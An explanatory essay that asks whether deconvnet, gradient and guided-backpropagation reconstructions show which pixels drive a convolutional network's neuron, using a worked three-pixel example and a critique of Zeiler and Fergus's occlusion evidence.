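# Do feature reconstructions show which pixels drive a neuron?

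## What it means for a pixel to be responsible for an activation

Image-recognition networks turn an array of pixel values into a label through a very large number of intermediate values. A unit, or neuron, is one of these intermediate values, and its activation is the number it takes for a given image. Training adjusts the network's weights until the labels are mostly right, but engineers don't choose what each unit responds to, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. One way is to trace a single activation back to the pixels. This can give a reconstruction, which is a picture made by sending the activation backward through the network, or, more generally, an attribution map, which gives each pixel or patch a score for its part in the activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes attribution as the study of what part of an example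 is "responsible for the network activating a particular way". Whether a given map is right depends on which of several meanings of "responsible" the reader has in mind.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvnet, which runs a network's operations in reverse from one activation. They made the early and influential claim that the resulting picture resembles a small piece of the original image, with "structures weighted according to their contribution" to the activation. If they are right, a reconstruction in which a dog's eyes and nose stand out is evidence that the eyes and nose did most to raise the activation.

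There is decent evidence that feature reconstructions show which pixels drive a neuron. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the nine image patches that most strongly activated a group of units appear to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlight the grass in the background, which someone looking at the patches alone could easily miss. Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of an image with a grey square, and activity fell sharply when the square hid the region that the reconstruction showed.

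Another reason for doubt is that the deconvnet reuses information that the network recorded while processing the image, so we should expect its pictures to look somewhat like the image whatever the unit does. In the version published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus add in a footnote that they tried a rule closer to the network's own forward computation and found the pictures "significantly less clear". A clearer picture is better for viewing, but it does not necessarily weight the pixels correctly. They also do not define "contribution", so it is unclear what a correct weighting would be.

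### Forward and backward through a network

Zeiler and Fergus worked with convolutional networks, which repeat a few operations layer after layer. Convolution slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The first layer of their network has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, and each position in that grid is one unit. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then keeps positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Max pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to the shrunken maps, so a unit higher up depends on a larger patch of the image, through a longer chain of these operations.

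This computation from pixels to label is the forward pass. A backward pass starts with a signal at one chosen unit and carries it back to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes what happens at each operation. At a convolution, the signal travels back along the same weights. At max pooling, it goes entirely to the position that held the largest value. At a ReLU, it passes only if the input there was positive in the forward pass. The values that reach the pixels are the derivatives of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel, and together they form the gradient. The deconvnet's backward pass is nearly the same and differs mainly at the ReLU.

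### Three meanings, worked on one small unit

A real unit has too many inputs to check by hand, so it helps to have one that is small enough to solve completely. Take an image of three pixels, x = (2, 1, 1), on a brightness scale where 0 is black and 2 is white. Three intermediate units feed the unit of interest, a:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(3) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3) = ReLU(2) = 2
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1) = ReLU(−1) = 0
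- a = ReLU(h1 − h2 + h3) = ReLU(1) = 1

Pixel 2 contributes equally to h1 and h2, so the subtraction cancels it. For any image on this scale, a equals ReLU(x1 − x3), so the unit measures how much brighter pixel 1 is than pixel 3.

Sensitivity is the rate at which the activation changes when a pixel changes slightly. For this image h1 and h2 are active and h3 is not, so near this image a is x1 − x3 and the gradient is (1, 0, −1). Brightening pixel 1 slightly raises the activation by the same amount, and brightening pixel 3 lowers it. Simonyan and colleagues rank pixels by the size of this derivative because it shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. This treats the network as linear near the image, so the ranking's accuracy depends on how good that approximation is.

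The approximation can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. An input on the flat part has a gradient of zero, even though it alone moved the output off zero. The paper finds the same defect in the deconvnet.

A pixel's contribution is its share of the activation. The simplest way to calculate it is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. For the small unit this gives (2, 0, −1), and the shares add up to 1, which is the activation. (They add up exactly because the unit has no constant terms. With them, part of the activation would belong to no pixel.) In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use investments to explain how contribution differs from sensitivity. Suppose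 capital in ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar is better put in the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

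Dividing an activation into shares that add up to the right total is neither unique nor sure to be meaningful, as Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They want positive shares to mean evidence for the output and negative shares to mean evidence against it. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. On the small unit, that would give (2/3, 0, 1/3), which also sums to 1 but makes pixel 3 appear to support the activation when it holds it down.

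Extra requirements narrow the choice of attribution method. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) start with the requirement that the pixels' shares account for the output relative to some baseline input. They add that a pixel that never affects the output gets zero, and that the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of their shares. For a smooth function, any method that meets all three requirements gives each pixel the gradient multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is regular enough, they can bound this remainder by the function's curvature. They take this result as a sign that the requirements are too restrictive, and they see no consensus on what a correct attribution would be.

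A pixel's removal effect is how much the activation falls when another value replaces that pixel. Suppose we set the small unit's pixels to zero one at a time. The activation falls from 1 to 0 without pixel 1, stays at 1 without pixel 2, and rises to 2 without pixel 3, so the removal effects are (1, 0, −1).

| | Gradient | Gradient times input | Fall in activation when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
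| Pixel 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pixel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Even here the three answers differ for pixel 1. The gradient is 1 per step of brightness, and pixel 1 is two steps above black, so its share is 2. But the activation starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero. It falls from 1 to 0 as pixel 1 darkens from 2 to 1, then stays at 0 as the pixel darkens to black, so the removal effect is 1. The gradient is also 1, but this is a coincidence, since the gradient is a slope and the removal effect is an amount. Ancona and colleagues give the general relationship between them, in which the removal effect equals the pixel's value times the average slope along the way to zero. For pixel 1 the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is one half and the removal effect is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

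Removal is appealing because it is an experiment. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one circumstance. They find 26 existing explanation methods based on simulated removal. A network needs a value for every pixel, so a removed pixel must be replaced, and the methods use zeros, blurring, or values drawn from other data. The choice matters a great deal for the small unit. Replacing each pixel in turn with white instead of black changes the removal effects from (1, 0, −1) to (0, 0, 1). Pixel 1 was already white, so it now seems irrelevant, while pixel 3 seems to be the only pixel supporting the activation.

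The effects of removing pixels one at a time also don't always add up to the effect of removing them together, because pixels can act in combination, which one score per pixel cannot record. The effects of blacking out pixels 1 and 3 separately sum to zero, but blacking out both together lowers the activation by 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared, including gradient times input and single-pixel removal, can predict the effect of removing every possible group of pixels only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all agree.

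Researchers have not settled on one meaning. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, still find no consensus on what such maps are for. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, separate two of the meanings when they trace how hidden units in image networks affect the output. They compute a map of sensitivity to each pixel, then a contribution map that weights this sensitivity by the pixel's value. Zeiler and Fergus's phrase most naturally suggests shares of the activation, but they offered a removal experiment as the check. A pixel's share and the effect of removing it can disagree, as pixel 1 shows.

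### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Under any of these meanings, a map can look right and be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies directly to images. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

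Being useful to people also doesn't make an explanation faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, and their performance would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

Ancona and colleagues describe a milder case in a real network that classifies handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image produced a tidy map, with high scores for the empty space in the middle of the digit. Removing single pixels produced a more scattered map. When the researchers deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them, the scattered map's pixels had the larger effect until about 20 deletions, after which the tidy map's did. The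 tidy map was therefore the worse guide to the few most important pixels, though it was better for larger groups and highlighted the empty centre that a person would cite as the mark of a zero.

This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and it also shows why faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies with different assumptions. The small unit needs no proxy because we can work out the answer with algebra. For a unit deep in a real network, the best available option is to run several tests on each map, each of which the map could fail.

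A map of the pixels responsible for a unit's activation should change when a different unit is chosen. In the small example, h2 depends on pixels 2 and 3 and has the gradient (0, 1, 1), whereas the gradient of a is (1, 0, −1). A method that returned the same map for both would describe the image rather than either unit.

One way to test a picture of which pixels drive a neuron is to compare it with the picture from a network with random weights. If the two are the same, the picture cannot depend on anything the network learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats this test as a case of a wider rule, that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it.

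A map of the responsible pixels should change with the image in the way the computation requires. If we swap pixels 1 and 3, the image becomes (1, 1, 2) and the activation of a is zero. No small change to any pixel will change that activation, so a sensitivity map should be blank.

We can also test whether the map predicts what happens when pixels change, but we have to specify what replaces them, because black and white led to opposite conclusions about pixel 3. When black is the substitute, gradient times input correctly predicts the result for pixels 2 and 3. For pixel 1, it predicts a fall of 2, but the activation falls by 1.

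## The 2013 deconvnet and its occlusion check

The deconvnet was originally a model for learning features from photographs without labels. Zeiler (2014) describes this version in his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. For each photograph, the model searched for a small set of feature values from which its filters could rebuild the pixels, and training adjusted the filters to bring the rebuilt image closer to the original. Once the pooling positions are fixed, the path from features to pixels is linear, so the rebuilt image is the sum of the images made from each feature. A feature's contribution in this model is therefore clearly defined as the image it adds to that sum.

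Zeiler and Fergus attached the same downward path to a network trained only to classify images. Because this network was not trained to reconstruct images, the pictures no longer sum to any particular image. Zeiler and Fergus therefore need separate evidence for their claim that the pictures weight structures by their contribution to the neuron's activation.

### From one activation back to the pixels

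The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass. At each max-pooling step, it records which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value, and these records are called pooling switches. The researcher then chooses one activation, sets every other activation in that layer to zero, and passes the result back down through the layers. Each layer applies three operations.

**Unpooling** partly reverses max pooling. If a neighbourhood holds the values (1, 7, 0, 3), max pooling outputs only the 7, and a switch records its position. Unpooling places a signal of 5 from the layer above at that position, giving (0, 5, 0, 0). The other three original values cannot be recovered. Zeiler and Fergus use switches to preserve the spatial structure of whatever excited the unit.

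**Rectification** sets negative signals to zero. The stated reason is that the ReLUs in the forward pass make every feature map non-negative, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. This reasoning does not consider that a negative signal means activity at that point would lower the chosen activation.

**Filtering** uses transposed filters, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. A 7 by 7 filter in the forward pass combines 49 values into one number, and the transposed filter spreads one number back over 49 positions in proportion to the weights. The 2013 version of the paper describes this as inverting the convolution, while the 2014 version says "approximately invert". The later wording is better because applying the transposed filter exactly reverses the convolution only in special cases.

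The three operations repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. The forward network also rescales its responses across feature maps, a step called contrast normalization. The deconvnet skips this step on the way back to the pixels. This omission and the ReLU rule are its only differences from the gradient.

Zeiler and Fergus stress that the reconstructions are not samples from the model, because the method doesn't generate new images from what the network has learned. It sends one unit's activation back to the pixels through pooling positions recorded from one photograph. A reconstruction that looks like a dog's face therefore doesn't show that the unit stores a picture of one.

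The switches matter a great deal here. As Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out, they seem to be the only place, apart from the starting value, where the deconvnet uses information about the image. The filters and the rectification rule are the same for every photograph. Some months before the deconvnet paper, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had reconstructed a photograph of a horse from the third layer of a network. With max pooling, many of the horse's edges survived. When they drew the pooling positions at random, with equal chances for every position, almost all of the structure disappeared, especially if they did this in the lower layers. (The random positions probably changed the forward pass as well, so the switches may not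 explain the whole loss.)

Networks without pooling have no switches for the deconvnet to use. As expected, *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found no sharp, recognisable structure in deconvnet pictures from the higher layers of such a network. Conversely, *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reports that adding max pooling to a network with random weights produced readable pictures. Much of what a viewer recognises may therefore come from the image rather than the unit.

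### The procedure on a unit we can solve

The small three-pixel unit shows that the procedure can get the weighting wrong. For the image (2, 1, 1), pixel 1 raises its activation, pixel 2 has no effect, and pixel 3 lowers it. The deconvnet handles it as follows:

1. The signal starts at a with the value 1, and rectification leaves it unchanged.
2. The transposed weights send 1 to h1, −1 to h2 and 1 to h3.
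3. Rectification removes the −1, which leaves (1, 0, 1).
4. The next set of transposed weights gives 1 − 1 = 0 for pixel 1, 1 for pixel 2 and 1 for pixel 3.

The reconstruction is (0, 1, 1). The only pixel that supports the activation is missing, and the other two are equally bright. Part of the error comes from rectification, which deletes the signal through h2 that should have cancelled pixel 2. The rest comes from h3, which was inactive for this image but receives a signal anyway, because the deconvnet doesn't check which ReLUs were active.

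This unit is artificial and has no pooling, and such errors may partly cancel in a network with hundreds of feature maps. But the procedure does not guarantee that a brighter pixel contributed more. Samek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about deconvnet maps of a classifier's output. They find no formula that relates the scores to the output, because the method discards negative evidence and does not normalize the signal from layer to layer.

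### Nine activations per feature map

Before the deconvnet, researchers could display first-layer filters directly as pictures, but had few good options for higher layers. One was to search for a single image that excites a unit as much as possible. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this doesn't show the variety of inputs that excite the unit, and used real images instead. Their images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5, they found the nine strongest activations across the validation images, which the network had not trained on. They made a separate reconstruction from each activation and printed it beside the image patch that produced the activation.

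The reconstructions vary less than the patches, and they change with depth. Layer 2 responds to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and textures such as mesh. Layer 4 has maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 has maps for whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. The layer 5 map that picks out background grass is the best example of a reconstruction adding information to the image, and it would have been easy to test. If grass drives this unit, covering the grass in the nine patches should lower the activation more than covering the foreground, but Zeiler and Fergus do not report doing this.

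The nine examples are also extreme cases. A layer 5 map has 13 by 13 positions and the validation set has 50,000 images, so each map produces about 8.5 million activations. We may learn little from the strongest nine about what activates the unit moderately, which happens much more often.

Zeiler and Fergus used the same method to follow features during training, reconstructing each map's strongest activation at several stages. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. Some pictures changed abruptly between stages, which they attributed to a change in which image produced the strongest activation. That explanation is reasonable, and it means a sudden change in the picture need not reflect a sudden change in the feature.

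### Better filters from looking at pictures

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues had set the ImageNet record in 2012. Its first-layer filters were 11 by 11 pixels and had a stride of 4, meaning they moved 4 pixels at a time. Many captured very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and the reconstructions from layer 2 contained aliasing, a false regular pattern caused by sampling too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2. Their copy of the original network had a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images, and the new network had 16.5%. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses.

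This is good evidence that looking at the pictures helps engineers, but weak evidence that the pictures weight pixels correctly. Half of the diagnosis came from first-layer filters, which can be seen without a deconvnet. The new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, so the first-layer changes may not account for the whole gain. In his thesis, Zeiler reports an error of 16.4% for a network that kept the 11 by 11 filters and the stride of 4 but had many more feature maps in layers 3 to 5.

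Some of the aliasing may have come from the deconvnet. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, show that a transposed convolution covers some pixels more often than others when the filter size is not a multiple of the stride. With 11 by 11 filters and a stride of 4, the number of overlapping filters at a pixel ranges from 4 to 9. With 7 by 7 filters and a stride of 2, it ranges from 9 to 16, which is proportionally more even. We should therefore expect somewhat cleaner pictures from the new network whatever its features are. The stride causes the aliasing in both explanations, but only Zeiler and Fergus's implies that the old network's features were worse.

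### The grey square

The direct evidence for the claim is an occlusion experiment. Zeiler and Fergus took three test images and, for each, found the layer 5 feature map with the strongest response. They slid a grey square across each image and, at each position, recorded the total activity in that feature map, the probability of the correct class, and the most probable class. Zeiler's thesis adds a fourth image, of an ambulance.

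| Correct label | What the strongest layer 5 map responds to | What the class probability depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog |
| Ambulance | The front wheel | Many parts of the vehicle |

Activity fell when the square covered the reconstructed region. Zeiler and Fergus conclude from this that the reconstruction "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that this validates their other reconstructions.

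The experiment deserves some weight because it doesn't depend on the deconvnet. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) classes occlusion as a black-box method because it changes the input and measures the response, whereas the deconvnet works through the network's weights. An error in the deconvnet's backward rules therefore can't affect the grey-square result. The result could also have contradicted the claim. If the reconstruction had shown the text on the car while the feature map responded to the wheel, covering the text would have made little difference to the response.

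The experiment supports the view that, in a few images, a reconstruction finds roughly the right region for a strongly active feature map. It gives much less evidence about other reconstructions, because it tested only the strongest of layer 5's 256 feature maps in each image. Zeiler and Fergus did not test layers 2 to 4 or weakly active maps. They present the falls in activity as coloured maps, without summary numbers or a comparison with another method.

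A comparison would have been useful because the rough region is not very hard to find. The pixels that can affect a unit form its receptive field, and *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that their influence decays quickly from the middle of this field towards its edges. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the region that matters with a finer version of the occlusion experiment. They took the images that most excited a unit, covered each one with an 11 by 11 patch at about 5,000 different positions, and recorded the change in activation each time. They then centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them. For units after the last pooling step in an ImageNet network, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide in theory, but the region that mattered was about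 70 pixels wide, or 13% of the area. A plain disc of that width, drawn around the unit's position without any backward pass, might do quite well in the grey-square experiment. Reconstructions would have to do better than the disc to show that they carry more information than it does.

The reconstruction and the experiment also differ in what they cover. A reconstruction comes from one activation, at one position in the feature map, while the recorded activity is the sum over all positions in that map. If several faces in a picture excite the same map, covering one of them lowers the sum, but we can't infer from this what happened to the unit in the reconstruction.

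Grün and colleagues found that the colour of the square also changes which features appear important. They warn that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a plain square may add a feature to the image as well as hide part of it. Zhou and colleagues filled their patches with random pixel values to reduce this risk.

### Regions and pixel weights

Even a perfect result with the grey square would not test the weights on individual pixels. The small unit's deconvnet picture is (0, 1, 1), which is wrong for all three pixels. If a wide grey square with the value 1 covers all three, the image becomes (1, 1, 1) and the activation falls from 1 to 0. The reconstruction seems to pass because the activation fell when the square covered the region it showed, but any other picture of the same three pixels would pass for the same reason.

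Smaller squares reveal the error. Covering pixels 2 and 3, which are bright in the reconstruction, changes nothing because they were already grey, but covering pixel 1, which the reconstruction leaves out, reduces the activation to 0. A test of pixel weights has to cover parts of the region separately and check whether covering the parts that are brighter in the reconstruction changes the activation more.

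Zeiler makes the stronger claim in his thesis, writing that differences in contrast within a reconstruction show which parts of the image contribute most to the activation. He gives the lips and eyes of a face as an example. The published experiment closest to this scale appears in the 2013 version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper but not in the 2014 version. In five photographs of dogs, they masked the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random part of the dog. For each pair of dogs, they measured how often the same mask changed the features in opposite directions, so a lower score means a more consistent effect. In layer 5, the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts.

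This suggests that layer 5 represents eyes and noses similarly across different dogs, which makes it more plausible that some units respond to them. But the measure combines all the layer's features and ignores the size of each change. Zeiler and Fergus did not compare it with any reconstruction. We still don't know whether hiding a bright eye lowers a given unit's activation more than hiding the dimmer fur beside it.

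### The text and the wheel

The pixels that drive a unit can differ from those that drive the network's output. In the car image, the strongest layer 5 feature map responds to the text on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" falls most when the square covers the wheel. Both can be true because the output depends on all 256 feature maps, through two further layers of 4,096 units each, and a large activation may have little influence on a given class. Suppose a class score were 0.1 times a text activation plus 2 times a wheel activation, and the activations were 10 and 3. Removing the text would lower the score by 1, while removing the wheel would lower it by 6.

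Zeiler and Fergus partly blur this difference. They argue that because the network learned to tell classes apart, the reconstructions implicitly show which parts of the image are useful for doing so. This may hold on average, but the text on the car is a counterexample from their own paper. In his thesis, Zeiler also says that the reconstructions contain little background because the background is irrelevant to the class, but the grass map responds to background. A faithful reconstruction of the grass unit should show grass, whether or not grass helps the network name the object.

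Zhou and colleagues used separate experiments to find what drove a scene-classifying network's output and what drove its individual units. For the output, they removed objects from an image one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct class score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedroom images, the bed was among the remaining objects 87% of the time. They used the small random patches only for individual units.

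Unlike a unit's activation, a class probability can also fall because another class has gained, since the probabilities for all the classes must sum to 1. In the Pomeranian image, covering the dog's face while leaving a ball visible changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". The ball therefore affects how far the probability of "Pomeranian" falls, even if the feature map for dog faces doesn't respond to the ball.

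## Guided backpropagation and the three ways back through a ReLU

Apart from contrast normalization, the deconvnet differs from the gradient only at the ReLU. If it handled the ReLU the same way, its pictures would show how sensitive the activation is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, uses a third rule at the ReLU.

### The deconvnet as an altered gradient

About a month after the deconvnet's release, Simonyan and colleagues compared it with the gradient one type of layer at a time. At a convolution, both use the same flipped filter. At max pooling, both send the signal to the position that the pooling switch records. The two differ at the ReLU, but Simonyan and colleagues call the deconvnet's rule there only "slightly different" and treat the deconvnet as, in effect, a gradient. The two seem less alike than that in the small three-pixel unit, whose gradient is (1,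 0, −1) and whose deconvnet picture is (0, 1, 1). The unit has no pooling or contrast normalization, so the ReLU rule must account for the whole difference.

Their own gradient maps explain class scores, though the calculation can start from any unit. They begin with a score that is linear in the pixels, S = w · x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. For a deep network, they replace w with the derivative of the score at the given image. They then drop the sign of each derivative and keep the largest value across the three colour channels, which gives one number per pixel. For the small unit, dropping the sign turns (1, 0, −1) into (1, 0, 1). The map still marks the two pixels that matter, but it no longer shows that pixel 3 lowers the activation.

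They entered these maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, in which a program has to draw a box around the main object. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as examples of the object and the bottom 30% as examples of the background, and a segmentation program used the colours of both to fill in the rest. This gave a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. That is good for a network trained only on labels, and it suggests that the gradient of a class score tends to be large on the object. But the segmentation program also helped find the object, and, as with the grey square, finding the right region is weak evidence about the pixels inside it.

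*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) tests how well such a linear approximation holds by multiplying each value in a layer by its gradient and adding up the products. This sum would equal the output exactly if the rest of the network were linear and had no constant terms. For 20 class scores across the ImageNet validation images, the sums correlated almost perfectly with the scores when computed from most hidden layers, but much less well when computed from the pixels. So although a gradient map is exact for tiny changes to pixels, it may be a poor guide to how much of the output each pixel accounts for.

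### The three rules on the small unit

Let z be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and let g be the signal that reaches the same ReLU from above in the backward pass. The notation 1[…] stands for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The signal that continues downward is:

- Gradient: g × 1[z > 0]
- Deconvnet: g × 1[g > 0]
- Guided backpropagation: g × 1[z > 0] × 1[g > 0]

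Grün and colleagues distinguish the methods by where the information in their masks comes from. The gradient's mask comes from below, since it depends on how the image activated the network. The deconvnet's comes from above, since it depends on whether a unit would help or hinder the chosen activation, and guided backpropagation uses both masks.

The small unit is a useful test because its three intermediate units include the cases on which the rules disagree. Their forward inputs are (3, 2, −1), and the backward signal reaching them is (1, −1, 1). All three rules keep the signal at h1. At h2 the signal is negative, so only the gradient keeps it. At h3 the forward input is negative, so only the deconvnet keeps the signal. Each method then sends the remaining signal back to the pixels along the same weights.

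| | Signal kept at h1, h2, h3 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Deconvnet | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in activation when set to black | | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The deconvnet misses pixel 1, which drives the unit, because it passes a signal back through the inactive h3. Guided backpropagation corrects this error by blocking the signal at any ReLU whose forward input was not positive.

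Blacking out pixel 2 changes nothing, but both modified rules credit it because they discard the negative signal at h2 that should have cancelled that credit. Discarding this signal also hides the suppressing effect of pixel 3, so the pixel appears supporting in the deconvnet picture and irrelevant in the guided picture.

The modified rules' maps also depend on how the unit is written. For any image on this brightness scale, the small unit has the same activation as a single ReLU with weights (1, 0, −1) on the pixels. For that simpler version, all three rules return (1, 0, −1), because the only ReLU has a positive input and a positive signal, and none of the rules removes negative values at the pixels. The gradient is therefore the same for both versions, but the other two maps differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists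 the property that the modified rules lack here as implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for models that compute the same function.

Changing a pixel has the same effect on the activation in both versions, so a picture of which pixels drive the activation should not depend on the network's inner workings. That dependence is reasonable in a picture meant for studying h1 and h2.

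### A network without pooling

Guided backpropagation came out of an attempt to simplify image networks. *Striving for Simplicity* replaces each max-pooling layer with a convolution that moves two positions at a time, which shrinks the feature maps just as pooling does. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the best of these networks had an error of 9.08%, versus 9.74% for its counterpart with pooling. A larger version performed nearly as well on ImageNet as the record-setting network of 2012, with about a sixth as many weights. Pooling was therefore less necessary than most engineers had assumed, and a method that relied on pooling switches would not work for every good network.

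Without switches, the deconvnet must return the same picture of a given unit for every photograph, apart from overall brightness. Springenberg and his co-authors obtained clear patterns this way for each filter in the first three layers. They suggest that the method failed in higher layers because units there respond to many different arrangements of pixels, so no single pattern can represent them. Getting a reasonable picture of such a unit requires using a particular image.

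Guided backpropagation gets its information about the image from the ReLU masks, which record the units in each ReLU layer that were active for this photograph. The masks constrain the signal's path much as switches do, and the pictures were equally good with and without switches. This is also a reason for caution, because the masks can carry the image's structure into a picture whichever unit is chosen, and a later proof shows that both modified methods partly recover the image.

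Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals because they correspond to neurons "which decrease the activation of the higher layer unit we aim to visualize". This is a choice to show what excites the unit. *Striving for Simplicity* does not derive this choice from a definition of contribution, and it notes in its diagram of the three rules that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. It calls the result an "imputed version".

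### Sharper pictures and better pictures

That paper's evidence for guided backpropagation is how a few images look. The researchers added max pooling to their network after training to give the deconvnet the switches it needs. They then compared pictures from all three methods, and guided backpropagation's were much clearer in the highest layers. They acknowledge that adding pooling so late may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures for four photographs. Grün and colleagues also judged it the sharpest method, based on images of a bird and a saxophone.

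Guided backpropagation is still valued for its sharp maps, although a sharper map is better only if the detail it removes was wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, credits the method with "higher interpretability quality with sharper visualizations". Researchers still use it, for example on heart recordings in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025).

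Gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the background. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether this noise reflects what the network uses. They covered the same corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels, which could not help predict the label, and trained a network on these images. The gradient was still clearly above zero in that corner. They conclude that gradient maps can be misleading.

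This conclusion seems too strong. The experiment shows that the corner is useless for the task, not that the network ignores it. A network can be slightly sensitive to useless pixels, and a correct sensitivity map should show that. Kim and colleagues explain that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features between layers, which implies that those features reach the output. Removing them may make the picture easier to read, but it also hides the network's sensitivity to them.

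*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compared ten methods on a network that answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 objects. The answer depends on one object, so a good map should put most of its total score there. Guided backpropagation put 58% of its score on the right object on average, compared with 49% for the gradient. The deconvnet was one of the two worst methods.

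This test is better evidence than a few attractive pictures, and it supports guided backpropagation over the deconvnet. Guided backpropagation's advantage over the gradient is less certain. The gradient did better, 82% to 76%, when the object covered more than 1,000 pixels. The test also converts every score to a positive number, so it doesn't penalize a map for hiding suppression or getting its sign wrong. And because it concerns the network's answers, it doesn't show how the methods compare on hidden units.

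### The case for showing only excitation

Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) make the clearest argument for blocking negative signals, in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*. They point out that a pixel can raise a unit's activation either by activating a feature that supports the unit or by helping to turn off a feature that suppresses it. In the second case, the pixel is evidence that something is absent. A photograph lacks far more things than it contains, so they think it makes more sense to show only the evidence for what is present.

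They applied the method to a network that works out which way up a photograph is. In one indoor scene, the guided picture highlighted the outline of a light fixture, a sensible cue because most such fixtures hang from the ceiling. In an upside-down photograph that the network had judged to be upright, the picture highlighted a wine glass, and they suggest that the network mistook it for a light fixture. The method can thus produce a specific and plausible hypothesis about an error. They call their readings speculative, and they do not report directly testing this one by covering the glass to see whether the network changes its answer.

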